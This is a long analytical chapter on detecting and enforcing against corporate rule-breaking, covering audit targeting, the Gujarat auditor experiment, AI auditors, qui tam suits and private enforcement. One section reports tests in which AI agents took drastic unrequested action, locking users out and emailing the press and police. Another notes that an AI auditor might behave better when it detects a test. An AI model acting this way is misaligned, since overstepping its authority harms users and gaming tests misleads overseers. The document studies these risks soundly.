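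Once an anomaly is found, ownership registers can help identify who is responsible. Suppose three companies bid for a road contract at suspiciously similar prices. If the registers show that two of them share a director and the third is registered at their address, the bids look less independent. But the match may be wrong, because two directors can have the same name and hundreds of unrelated firms may use the same registered office. A false link is more damaging than a false anomaly because it casts suspicion on a particular person.

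Even a genuine discrepancy can have an innocent explanation. The $20,000 missing from the declaration might be an advance on the next shipment, or payment for a machine that the importer declared separately. Investigators have to ask for an explanation and test it. AI can list the innocent explanations and identify which document would confirm or rule out each one, which spares honest importers some trouble and strengthens the remaining cases.

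### Money stopped, found and recovered

Anti-fraud agencies often measure their success in money, but "fraud caught" can mean several things. For example, a health-care agency's software might block $10 million in suspicious claims before payment, and its investigators might find another $6 million in false claims it had already paid. Courts then order providers to repay $4 million, of which the agency collects $1 million. The agency could still announce that it had tackled $16 million of fraud.

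The $10 million in prevented payments is the hardest of these figures to verify, because some of the blocked claims may be genuine. If providers resubmit $3 million of them with better paperwork and the agency pays, it has prevented at most $7 million. Procurement figures need a further adjustment. An agency that rejects a rigged $5 million bid for a road still has to build the road, and if an honest contractor charges $4 million, the agency saves only $1 million.

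The $6 million is the amount identified, which may include sums that providers successfully dispute, just as a tax authority's assessments may shrink on appeal. Even after an agency identifies a rival's fraud, the rival loses only its legal costs and perhaps its reputation until it pays.

Prevention and deterrence help a compliant competitor most. Money recovered is the firmest evidence that detection had an effect, but it can understate the benefit. In Brazil, for example, enforcement by the environmental agency Ibama reduced deforestation even though it collected few of its fines. An honest account of an AI system would therefore report the amounts blocked, found and collected separately, and subtract from each what the agency using the system would have achieved with its old methods.

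### AI systems that report misconduct

Satellites and records show what a firm did but seldom what its managers intended. An email in which a manager tells a clerk to declare half the value of the alloy is much stronger evidence of fraud than a low declaration alone. Until recently, only employees and the people they wrote to would have come across such an email. Companies now give AI agents access to their email, accounts and contracts, so an agent may come across one too.

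Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents to help enforce the law as well as be subject to it, and argues that their abilities could both strengthen and undermine legal institutions. In his example, a start-up founder has one agent collect data from websites, another search patents for product ideas and a third prepare forecasts for investors, all without supervision. The forecasts might amount to fraudulent misrepresentation. A fourth agent asked to check the investors' documents could notice that the sales figures had no basis.

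In tests, language models have reported apparent wrongdoing without being asked to. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) described scenarios in which users were doing something seriously wrong and Claude Opus 4 had command-line access and an instruction to take initiative. The model often took drastic action, such as locking users out of systems or emailing the press and law enforcement. Anthropic warned that this could misfire if an agent had incomplete or misleading information.

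In *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) used staged cases of misconduct to study the behaviour more systematically. How often agents reported misconduct to outsiders varied widely between model families. Agents reported more when the prompt encouraged them to act morally, and less when they had a more complex task or a detailed workflow to follow. The absence of a report is therefore poor evidence that a company is honest, since the agent's task or instructions may have made it less likely to report.

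Tests with planted wrongdoing can show how often an agent reports real misconduct, but not how often it would accuse an innocent company. The rate of false accusations matters more, for the same reason as with the classifier. Suppose agents carry out a million assignments, and one in a thousand involves serious misconduct. If they report 60% of the real cases and falsely report 1% of the others, they send 600 correct reports and 9,990 false ones. For half the reports to be correct, the false-report rate would have to fall to about 0.06%.

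An agent also tends to lack context. It may flag two sets of accounts when one is for tax and the other for shareholders, or a payment that looks like a bribe but that a lawyer has already approved. This is a good reason to raise the matter inside the company first, with a compliance officer or auditor who can look at documents the agent has not read. The agent should be able to point to the exact email or entry, so they can check the evidence without relying on its judgement.

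Internal reporting works when the owner wants to know about violations. A lawful manufacturer would be glad to learn that its purchasing manager takes bribes, but the rival manufacturer would turn the reporting off. The rival has less control over agents that work for its suppliers, banks and customers, which have their own records of the same transactions. If the alloy supplier's agent prepares an invoice for $40,000 and the rival asks for a second one showing $20,000, the request is evidence, and the supplier has a record of it.

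## Choosing whom to audit and getting truthful audits

A suspicious reading or a mismatched invoice is only a reason to investigate further. No agency can audit every firm that deserves it, so it has to choose its targets well and get truthful reports from the auditors. A computer model may improve the choice of targets, but it doesn't remove an auditor's incentive to overlook pollution when the audited firm is paying him.

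### What the ranking should predict

A targeting model learns from past audits by comparing what the agency knew about each firm beforehand, such as its size, industry and record, with what the auditors found. It then scores firms that nobody has audited yet, and the agency audits the highest-scoring firms first until its budget runs out.

The order of the list depends on what the score predicts. Suppose an agency can visit only one of three plants.

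| Plant | Chance of a violation | Yearly harm if there is one | Expected harm | Harm an audit would prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | $50,000 | $40,000 | $30,000 |
| B | 20% | $1 million | $200,000 | $40,000 |
| C | 30% | $400,000 | $120,000 | $100,000 |

An audit does the most good at C. An agency that wants to catch violators would pick A instead, and one that goes where the expected harm is greatest would pick B. But B is nearly bankrupt and can't afford a filter, so an audit there would change little.

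Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimated how much the choice of whom to inspect matters for workplace safety. They studied a programme in which the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) picked some workplaces for inspection at random. On average, an inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a drop of 9%. Using machine learning, they calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit would prevent the most. Inspecting those with the most expected injuries would have done nearly as well, and is easier for an agency because it has records of injuries but must estimate the effect of an inspection.

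The doubling is a calculation from past data. In 2024 the researchers were still urging OSHA to adopt the method, in *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*.

Tax agencies can rank people by how much money auditing them brings in. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an extra $1 spent on auditing Americans in the top tenth of incomes yields more than $12, compared with $5 for those in the bottom half. Most of this money arrives after the audit. Boning and colleagues followed people audited at random and found that better compliance in later years brings in at least three times as much as the audit itself. Hendren and Sprung-Keyser (2025) report that $1 of auditing initially raises $2.17 on average, and $3.20 for people between the 99th percentile and the top 0.1%. Adding the money from later compliance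 brings the total for that group to about $12.80.

The later gains are fairly similar across incomes, so an agency that looked only at immediate revenue would still put the rich first. But it would value each audit at about a quarter of its worth and do too few of them. The estimate leaves out the extra tax people pay because a neighbour was audited, so the full return may be higher. But some of the money comes from people who made honest mistakes.

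A compliant competitor might prefer a different ranking, based on the total advantage a rival gains by breaking rules. The rival manufacturer's $1 million advantage comes from saving $750,000 by not treating its acid and $250,000 by not paying duty. The customs service would rank it by the unpaid duty and the environmental regulator by the untreated acid, and neither would see the whole advantage unless they shared information.

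### Why some audits should stay random

Suppose a tax office has always audited restaurants and never law firms. Its records will include many restaurants that cheat and no law firms that do, so a model trained on them will recommend auditing restaurants again. The next year's records will then seem to confirm its advice. The office can discover the error only by auditing some businesses at random, regardless of how the model ranks them. If the model predicts that 1% of low-ranked businesses cheat, and 200 random audits of them find 16 that do, the true rate is probably closer to 8%.

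Random audits also let an agency measure what audits achieve. If it picks the worst firms instead, it can't easily tell how much of any later improvement would have happened anyway. The workplace and tax studies could measure the effect of a visit because visits were assigned at random.

The other reason for random audits is that a firm certain it ranks low could otherwise cheat without risk. But a few random audits do little to deter such a firm. In the earlier example of an agency with 1,000 checks, the classifier left 93,500 of the 100,000 firms unflagged. If the agency spends 100 of its checks on unflagged firms, each has about a 0.1% chance of an audit. Even with a $10 million fine, the expected sanction is only about $11,000, which won't deter a firm that gains $1 million by cheating. Taking those 100 checks from flagged firms also means catching about 25 fewer cheats. The agency would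 do better to keep its scores secret and run a weighted lottery, in which any firm can be audited but a higher score makes an audit more likely.

### When inspectors choose better than the algorithm

In many countries the tax office has poor records, and its inspectors know things that no database contains. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) compares audits chosen by tax inspectors in Senegal with audits chosen by a transparent risk-scoring algorithm, each of which selected half of the country's annual audit programme. The algorithm's audits were 17 percentage points less likely to take place, detected 47% less evasion and were less cost-effective. They also did not reduce corruption, although reducing it is one of the usual arguments for taking the choice away from officials.

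The size of the gap is uncertain. The figures of 17 points and 47% come from the World Bank's *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (2026), while another version of the paper by Bachas and colleagues gives 18 points and 89%. The direction of the gap is the same in both.

A simple risk score is a weak test of AI, so the researchers also estimated how a machine-learning model would have performed. It would have raised detected evasion only moderately. They attribute the results to the inspectors' expertise, the complexity of the task and the limits of the data. The audit records date from 2018 to 2020, and a current language model could probably get more out of the same invoices and contracts, but it still couldn't find income that appears in none of them.

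Algorithms did better than officials at valuing property in Senegal's capital. Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus algorithms*, varied how much the tax authority relied on each, and checked the results against valuations by real estate assessors. They attributed the officials' weaker performance to limited knowledge rather than collusion. For a given tax bill, owners did not mind whether an algorithm had set it. The two experiments may have had different results because a building's size and location are visible, whereas an evader hides what the auditor is looking for.

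### Paying auditors to tell the truth

The best evidence on truthful auditing comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1995 farmers there went to court because the state had not stopped factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal, according to 3ie (2019), an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes. In response, the High Court required the most polluting plants to hire outside firms to audit them every year.

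Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to measure its air and water pollution in three seasons of the year and report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The board could strike off auditors for false reports, and a plant that filed no report risked losing its water and electricity. Yet a plant could reportedly buy an audit for $200 to $300. The average price was about $480, while an honest audit of a textile factory cost about $800 to carry out, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

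*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment, run with the board, that changed the auditors' incentives. The experiment covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, and randomly placed about half under a new system for 2009 and 2010. The researchers assigned each plant in the new system an auditor at random, so it could no longer shop for a lenient one. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, which covered the measurements and left a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.

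In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The more accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

The remaining plants kept the old system. Back-checks at a sample of them showed that, across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as legal. For dust from boiler chimneys, auditors placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the legal limit and only 7% above it, while the back-checks found 19% in that range and 59% above the limit.

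The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued. Auditors under the new system put 39% of dust readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

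About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average concentrations were 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, mostly because of cleaner water. Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution. They had the most reason to, since the board threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% when a plant exceeded the limit by less than half. Truthful audits made the board more likely to learn of any violation, but a plant slightly over the limit still faced little risk of these penalties.

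The researchers introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. The changes probably depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent readings, and without random assignment, plants would still look for a lenient auditor. The accuracy bonus seems to have helped, since reported pollution under the new system jumped when the bonus began.

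Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated costs of $1,300 and benefits of $7,300 per plant, but warned that these figures rest on strong assumptions. The trial lasted only two years, and the colleges might have begun to collude with the auditors over a longer period. Around 30% of plants filed no report in a given year under either system. The central pool also held money raised for the study, so the trial did not test whether plants or taxpayers would pay for such a system permanently.

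### Why extra inspections achieved less

Alongside the audit trial, the same researchers tried sending inspectors more often. According to J-PAL, a research network that runs field experiments on poverty, the sample included 960 heavily polluting plants, 481 of which were to receive extra visits. Recently retired board staff helped raise the number of inspections from about two a year to four, according to a 3ie (2019) report. The report's preliminary analysis found that these plants received more citations for violations.

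Compliance rose only slightly, however. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) suspected that the extra inspections were poorly targeted, because the experiment had assigned them at random. When the board chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Using a model of the board's behaviour, Duflo and colleagues estimated that the inspections it chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

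The board achieved this with poor information about which plants polluted most, so truthful audits could also help it decide where to send its inspectors. An agency needs some random visits to check its judgement, but the result also implies that each one beyond that takes an inspector away from a plant where he would probably do more good.

### What AI auditors would change

The auditors in Gujarat were people, so applying the results to software takes some inference. Most obviously, software can check everything instead of a sample. If 20 of a firm's 10,000 invoices are false, an auditor who reads 60 of them has an 11% chance of seeing a false one. An AI auditor can read all 10,000, though it will wrongly flag some honest invoices, so people will have to check what it flags.

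AI saves less where an audit depends on physical measurements, because a language model can't take samples from a chimney. Duflo and colleagues put the cost per audit at about $120 for travel and about $400 for collecting and analysing samples. But AI could have helped the board detect invented readings. Three-quarters of the dust readings lay just below the limit, a pattern software could have found by comparing every report in the state. The board could then have sent its back-checkers to the auditors whose readings fell there most often.

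AI auditors are also easier to test. A regulator can plant false invoices in a set of accounts and see how many the software finds, then repeat the test with one detail changed. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical scheme by Rahman, in which an employer secretly changes something and checks whether the employee reports it. Such tests are easier to run on copies of electronic records than in factories.

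The regulator could test for bias towards the client by giving two copies of the same model identical accounts, telling one that the audited firm is paying and the other that the regulator is. If the first copy finds fewer violations, the regulator has direct evidence of a conflict of interest. The test would miss this bias if the model could tell it was being tested and behaved better as a result.

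However, copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose an auditor and an independent back-check each miss 20% of violations. Only 4% then escape both. If the back-checker uses the same model as the auditor, nearly 20% may escape. The two would also agree almost perfectly, so a bonus like the one in Gujarat would reward the auditor for an error it shared with the back-checker. At least some back-checks should therefore rely on something the model did not produce, such as a fresh water sample or an in-person count of warehouse stock.

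Audit firms would also make more similar mistakes. If 40 firms all license the same model, a trick that fools it works at every plant in the state, whereas a trick that fools one firm's own methods may not fool the rest.

The conflict of interest that corrupted the Gujarat audits would remain if software did the auditing, and shopping for a lenient auditor could become easier. A plant could run five AI auditors on its records in an afternoon and submit the most favourable report. A company that sold auditing software to polluters would have the same reason as the human auditors to become known for leniency.

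Alignment does not solve this problem. An aligned AI that takes instructions from the plant may refuse to falsify a reading but still agree to sample only on the cleanest day of the month. The plant's instructions could also make the AI less scrupulous, as the board's savings policy did in the purchasing experiment.

The remedies from Gujarat carry over fairly directly. The regulator, rather than the plant, would assign one of several approved models at random and pay for it from a fund that all plants pay into. The regulator would also write the instructions, receive the report at the same time as the plant, and keep a record of every run so that nobody could discard an unwelcome result.

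The regulator would still depend on the company that supplies the model. That company might have some of the audited plants as customers, or face audits itself under laws on AI developers. It can also change the model's behaviour with an update, deliberately or by accident. The regulator should therefore repeat its tests after every update, using planted violations that the supplier has never seen.

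## Lawsuits, bounties and other private enforcement

An accurate audit does little harm to a polluter if the regulator doesn't act on it. Sometimes a competitor, victim or whistleblower can start a case instead, which lawyers call private enforcement. The law limits who can bring these cases and for which violations, and it often gives most of the money to someone other than the person who brought the case.

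### Who may act and who gets paid

The table compares four routes available in the United States.

| Route | Who may act | What they must show | Who collects | Who bears a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-advertising suit | A firm that lost sales or reputation | A misleading claim that mattered to customers and hurt the firm | The firm | The firm, which pays its own lawyers |
| Qui tam suit | A person or company with evidence of fraud on the government | A knowingly false claim or statement about money | The government, which pays the person who sued 15–30% | Whoever sued, or their lawyers or funders |
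| Whistleblower award | An individual with original information | Enough for an agency to win its own case | The agency, which pays the individual a share | The individual, who may lose a job |
| Short sale | Anyone who can borrow the company's shares | Enough to convince other investors | The short seller | The short seller |

The first route comes from the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute. Suppose the rival manufacturer advertises its parts as cleanly made while it dumps acid in the river. If customers cared about that claim and the lawful manufacturer lost orders because of it, the lawful manufacturer can recover its lost profits and sometimes the rival's, and the court can order the rival to stop the advertisement. But if the rival says nothing about how it disposes of its acid, it has made no false statement, and the lawful manufacturer has no claim under this statute, however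 many orders it has lost.

In a qui tam suit, a private person, called the relator, sues on the government's behalf over fraud against the government. Congress authorized these suits in the False Claims Act, which it passed during the Civil War to catch cheating military suppliers. A defendant who loses owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. The case stays sealed at first while the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take it over. The relator receives 15–25% of the recovery if the department takes over and 25–30% if the relator goes on alone, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green's *DOJ FOCUS Initiative Prioritizes High-Quality Data Miner Actions by FCA Whistleblowers*.

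The rival manufacturer underpays duty by $250,000 a year, or $1 million over four years. It would owe triple that, $3 million, before penalties, and a relator who won without the government joining the case would get $750,000 to $900,000. The acid dumping would add nothing to either sum, because it harms people along the river but doesn't cheat the Treasury.

A whistleblower leaves the legal work to an agency. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, pays individuals 10–30% of what it collects when their information leads to sanctions above $1 million. Companies can't claim these awards, so the lawful manufacturer would get nothing for reporting a rival's false accounts. The rival's bookkeeper might get an award if she were willing to risk her job and the agency chose to act.

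Short sellers can profit from exposing a rule-breaker without going through an agency or court. They borrow shares, sell them and hope to buy them back for less. If the rival is a listed company, someone with proof of false accounts could borrow 100,000 shares, sell them at $50 each for $5 million and then publish the proof. If the price falls to $30, buying the shares back costs $3 million and leaves a profit of $2 million, less the borrowing fee. All this can happen within days. But if investors ignore the evidence and the price climbs to $80, the short seller loses $3 million, and would lose more if it kept climbing. A false accusation pays as well as a true one for as long as investors believe it, so short sellers have to consider laws against market manipulation and defamation.

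### Island Industries v. Sigma

The customs fraud in the manufacturing example resembles a real case. From 2010 to 2018, Sigma Corporation imported welded outlets, which are steel fittings that connect fire sprinklers to pipes, from China. The United States has charged an antidumping duty on fittings of this kind since 1992. Such duties apply to goods that foreign producers sell too cheaply, and the rate in this case was 182.9%. Sigma declared that it owed no antidumping duty.

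Island Industries, an American maker of pipe fittings, kept losing business to cheaper Chinese products, and one of its sales managers decided to find out why. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Ninth Circuit Decision Underscores Increasing False Claims Act Risks to U.S. Importers* (2025), he had no special knowledge of trade law, but he needed less than 24 hours, some Google searches and a conversation with a Commerce Department analyst to work out that the importer Sigma probably owed a duty on its products. Sigma's catalogue and website called the products welded outlets, while its customs forms called them steel couplings, which the duty didn't cover.

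Island sued Sigma and five other importers in 2017. The Justice Department investigated but declined to join, so Island continued alone. Three of the importers settled, two filed for bankruptcy, which stalled Island's claims against them, and only Sigma went to trial.

Island had to prove that Sigma made false statements and did so knowingly. The Commerce Department settled the first point by ruling that the duty covered Sigma's products. On the second, the Ninth Circuit's *Island Industries, Inc. v. Sigma Corporation* (2025) explains that the False Claims Act does not require intent to defraud, and that deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard of the truth is enough. A Sigma vice president testified that the company had not seen the 1992 order until 2017 or 2018. The sales manager's quick research counted against Sigma because it showed how easily the company could have checked.

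In 2021 the jury found that Sigma had underpaid by $8,085,546 on 205 customs entries. Tripling that gave $24,256,638, and penalties of $1,824,145 brought the total to $26,080,783. The trial court also awarded Island more than $2.7 million for lawyers' fees and costs. Because the government had declined the case, Island's share of the judgment should be between 25% and 30%, or $6.5 million to $7.8 million.

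Sigma appealed in 2022. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case in January 2023 and then waited for another court to decide whether the duty covered the fittings. The Ninth Circuit upheld the judgment on June 23, 2025. On August 21 it issued an amended opinion and refused to rehear the case.

Island waited eight years for its award. At the 15% annual return used earlier, its $6.5–7.8 million in 2025 was worth only $2.1–2.6 million when it sued. The delay also helped Sigma. Before interest and its own legal bills, its $26.1 million payment in 2025 cost the equivalent of $8.5 million in 2017, barely more than the duties it had avoided. Sigma probably gained less than the full amount of those duties, though, because they came to nearly twice the declared value of the goods, and it might not have imported the goods at all if it had expected to pay.

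Oddly, the appeal also means that in the western states a competitor can start a False Claims Act suit over evaded duties but the Justice Department can't. In 2004 the Ninth Circuit had ruled that the government must bring its own suits over such duties in the Court of International Trade, and that court then decided that it could not hear them under the False Claims Act. The *Island* decision lets a relator use the ordinary federal courts, but the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Ninth Circuit Exempts Relators From Ban on Customs-Based FCA Actions* (2025) points out that the old bar still applies to suits that the government begins.

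Relators cannot count on a result like Island's. A whistleblower sued the pipe maker J-M Manufacturing in 2006. Fifteen years later, the final judgment in *United States of America et al v. J-M Manufacturing Company, Inc* (Central District of California, 2021) awarded a test group of five public bodies a total of $162,000.

### Competitors and data protection in Europe

Some countries let a firm sue a competitor for breaking rules unrelated to advertising or public money. German law treats breaking certain rules of market conduct as unfair competition, and any competitor can ask a court to stop it.

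A German pharmacist used this law against the owner of the Lindenapotheke, a pharmacy that sold its medicines on Amazon. According to *GDPR Meets Unfair Competition Law*, he argued that buyers had not given the explicit consent that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires for processing data about their health. Two German courts agreed with him. Germany's Federal Court of Justice was less sure that he was entitled to sue, because enforcing the GDPR is in principle a job for national supervisory authorities (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2024).

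The EU court ruled for the competitor on October 4, 2024. The law firm Bristows' *CJEU confirms that competitors can sue for breaches of the GDPR* explains that the regulation's list of remedies is not complete, so national law can let competitors sue. According to LexBlog, the court thought that a competitor's injunction could protect customers particularly well, since a single order can prevent many breaches.

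EU law permits such suits but doesn't require member states to allow them, so a firm elsewhere in Europe depends on its own legislature. The claimant also receives no bounty. If he wins, he benefits because his competitor then has to obtain consent as he does. That may be reason enough for a large firm to sue, but a small one might prefer to complain to the authority and save the lawyer's fee. The German rule also covers only violations of rules meant to govern behaviour in the market, which might not include an ordinary limit on what a factory may put in a river.

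### Should the enforcer keep the fine?

Economists have argued for half a century about how much private enforcers should earn. Gary Becker and George Stigler proposed in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974) that anyone should be free to enforce the law and keep the fines, partly because this would discourage bribery. A manufacturer that expects a $10 million fine would pay a salaried inspector $1 million to drop the case, and the inspector, who gets none of the fine, would be better off too. An enforcer who could keep the $10 million would not accept much less, so a bribe would cost the manufacturer about as much as the fine.

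Relators get only a share of the recovery, so they and the defendant can still both gain from a private deal. A relator due 25% of $10 million would gain $1.5 million by taking $4 million to drop the case, and the manufacturer would save $6 million. The False Claims Act therefore requires the court and the Attorney General to consent before a relator can drop a suit, but this can't prevent a secret deal made before anyone files.

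William Landes and Richard Posner replied in *The Private Enforcement of Law* (1975) that bounties can produce too much enforcement. Bounties would undo the savings Becker expected from rare but severe punishment. If the fine rises tenfold, each catch pays ten times as much, so bounty hunters search harder and the probability of punishment rises when the state wants it to fall. Society then spends too much on detection, and nervous firms may give up lawful business that resembles a violation. Paying the enforcer only part of the fine reduces the excess.

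A. Mitchell Polinsky showed in *Private versus Public Enforcement of Fines* (1980) that private enforcers can also do too little. A private enforcer has to cover its costs from the fines it collects, and an effective one leaves few violators to fine. Suppose that checking 100 factories costs $600,000 a year and frightens all but two of them into treating their waste. If those two can pay only $200,000 each, a private enforcer loses $200,000 and gives up. A public agency should continue as long as the checks prevent more than $600,000 of damage, whatever it collects. The problem is worst where violators have little money, because the state can't increase the bounty by raising the fine.

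Unlike a bounty hunter, a competitor gains when the violation stops. Even without an award, Island could expect to win back some customers if Sigma had to pay the duty. A competitor may therefore bring cases that a bounty hunter would drop. But it still has no reason to count the benefit to other honest firms, and it won't sue a cheat in an industry where it sells nothing.

AI makes searching for violations cheaper, which helps with the shortage of enforcement that Polinsky described but could worsen the excess that worried Landes and Posner. A relator who would receive $2 million for a win and spends $200,000 on each case breaks even by winning one in ten. If AI cuts the cost to $20,000, one win in a hundred is enough. The 99 firms that defeat the relator's claims may each spend far more than $20,000 on their defense, which the relator doesn't pay for.

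### What AI has changed so far

Whistleblowers are filing more qui tam suits. The Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* reports 1,297 new suits in the year to September 2025, up from the previous record of 980. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports at least 780 more in the first half of fiscal 2026.

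Relators used to be mostly insiders, such as a hospital clerk who saw false bills. The Justice Department's *Civil Division Announces FOCUS Initiative for Data Miners Filing Qui Tam Complaints* attributes much of the recent surge to people and companies that search public data for signs of fraud. Gibson Dunn reports, using the department's figures, that these data miners have filed more than 45% of all qui tam complaints since fiscal 2024. Law360's *With Data And AI, Whistleblowers Set Off An FCA Tidal Wave* reported in June 2026 that relators increasingly use AI for this work, and that experts expect more companies to face false allegations as a result. The government's figures don't separate AI from older kinds of data analysis, so it is unclear how much AI has contributed to the surge.

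Settlements and judgments under the False Claims Act came to more than $6.8 billion in fiscal 2025, the most in any year, and $5.3 billion of that came from qui tam suits. But about $2.8 billion has yet to be collected because it depends on three verdicts under appeal, according to Mondaq's *False Claims Act Recoveries Reach Record $6.8 Billion In Fiscal Year 2025*. The law firm Phelps Dunbar reports that relators received $330 million, about 6% of the qui tam total. This is well below the 15% that a successful relator can normally expect, probably because the government pays relators out of money it has collected.

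These sums are weak evidence about data miners, since most of the cases began before the surge. They are also weak evidence about the lawful manufacturer's kind of problem, since more than $5.7 billion came from health care. Customs cases brought in just over $100 million in 2025, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Baseline, Not a Finish Line* (2026), but they are growing. In May 2026 a group of aluminium and warehousing companies agreed to pay about $550 million over duties they had evaded between 2011 and 2014, a record for customs fraud under the Act. The money comes from selling the group's warehouses and aluminium that the government had seized, according to Gibson Dunn.

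The False Claims Act restricts suits based on information that is already public. This is an obstacle for data miners but usually not for insiders, so a miner has a strong reason to persuade the government to take over the case. Unusual statistics may also have an innocent explanation. In *Integra Med Analytics v. Baylor Scott & White Health*, a data company sued a Texas hospital group because the group had billed Medicare for serious diagnoses unusually often. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2020, reasoning that the hospitals might have been quicker than others to follow new guidance on recording diagnoses.

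In April 2026 the Justice Department invited data miners to explain their methods and how they check their findings, and said it would favour those who investigate properly before they file. It has also become more willing to end weak cases. Claims Journal's *Ex-DOJ Official Sees More False Claims Act Cases Getting Tossed* (2026) reported in September that the department had encouraged its lawyers to dismiss more whistleblower suits, which it can do even when the whistleblower objects. Both policies make filing one well-checked complaint more worthwhile than filing many quick ones.

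There is less evidence on whether AI makes litigation cheaper. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), a randomized trial by Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues, law students finished most of the legal tasks considerably faster with AI tools. But writing a memo is a small part of a lawsuit, and the defendant's lawyers can buy the same tools. In Island's case, finding the fraud took a day without AI, while investigation, trial and appeals took another eight years. Software could have reduced the $2.7 million in fees and costs, but not the time the courts took to rule.

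The government could shorten some of the wait. In May 2026 the Justice Department told its lawyers to review new qui tam suits over state-run benefits programmes within 60 days where possible and 120 days at most. After that they should let the relator proceed, investigate further or seek dismissal. The timetable doesn't cover customs fraud, and Gibson Dunn doubts that the department can always keep to it.

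Litigation funders are also changing who bears the loss when a case fails. They pay for a suit in return for part of any award, and Gibson Dunn describes their influence as growing. Their backing may decide whether a small firm that could not survive losing can sue at all. It also lets people bring weak cases without risking their own money, if a funder is careless enough to back them.

### The constitutional challenge to qui tam suits

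American courts may yet bar private parties from suing on the government's behalf. The Constitution gives executive power to the President, and critics argue that Congress can't hand the government's lawsuits to people he neither appoints nor controls. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in a 2023 dissent that there were "substantial arguments" for this view, and two other justices wanted the Supreme Court to consider it in a suitable case. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *True Facts About False Claims* (2026) reports that most trial courts have since rejected the argument.

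A Florida judge accepted this constitutional challenge in 2024, in *Zafirov*. She held that relators act as officers of the United States, whom the Appointments Clause requires the government to appoint formally. The Eleventh Circuit overturned her decision on September 1, 2026. It reasoned that relators aren't officers because they don't hold a continuing position, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *Eleventh Circuit Holds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Do Not Violate the Appointments* (2026). Four other federal appeals courts had already rejected the challenge, according to Seyfarth's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of False Claims Act Qui Tam Provisions* (2026).

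The dispute continues because the Eleventh Circuit ruled only on the Appointments Clause. It sent *Zafirov* back to the trial court to consider two other arguments, that qui tam suits take executive power from the President and that they interfere with his duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed. Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA's Qui Tam Provisions* reports that similar challenges are pending in the Third and Fifth Circuits, and that the Third Circuit case involves a $1.64 billion award. The Supreme Court declined in May 2026 to hear a case that raised the constitutional question directly, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. ex rel. Streck v. Eli Lilly Co*.

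Relators can therefore keep suing for now, but a firm that files today and waits as long as Island did will need the law to remain in force until about 2034. If the Supreme Court struck it down, the lawful manufacturer could still tell customs officials about its rival's false declarations, but it could not pursue the case itself if they did nothing, or claim 25% or more of the proceeds.

### When the lawsuit is the weapon

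The most serious objection to private enforcement is that firms can use lawsuits to hurt competitors that have done nothing wrong. A firm can gain profit or market share by making its competitors' production more expensive, which economists call raising rivals' costs. A lawsuit can do this even if the plaintiff loses. If a groundless complaint costs $200,000 to bring and $800,000 to fight, and the defendant loses customers while under suspicion, the plaintiff may gain more than it spent even if the judge dismisses the complaint.

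In *Use of Antitrust to Subvert Competition* (1985), William Baumol and Janusz Ordover described how the firms keenest to invoke antitrust law, which exists to protect competition, may be those that are losing to competitors. A company whose competitor has found a cheaper way to make something can accuse it of predatory pricing, which means selling at a loss to drive others out. The rules are vague and a defendant that loses pays triple damages, so the efficient firm may decide that it is safer to raise its prices, which hurts the customers the law was meant to protect.

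This is awkward for constrained actors, because the lawful manufacturer's complaint also begins with sales lost to a competitor with lower costs. An outsider can't tell from the price alone whether those costs are low because the competitor has better machines or because it dumps acid in the river. Rule-breakers can also retaliate with their own suits, and they may have more money to spend on them.

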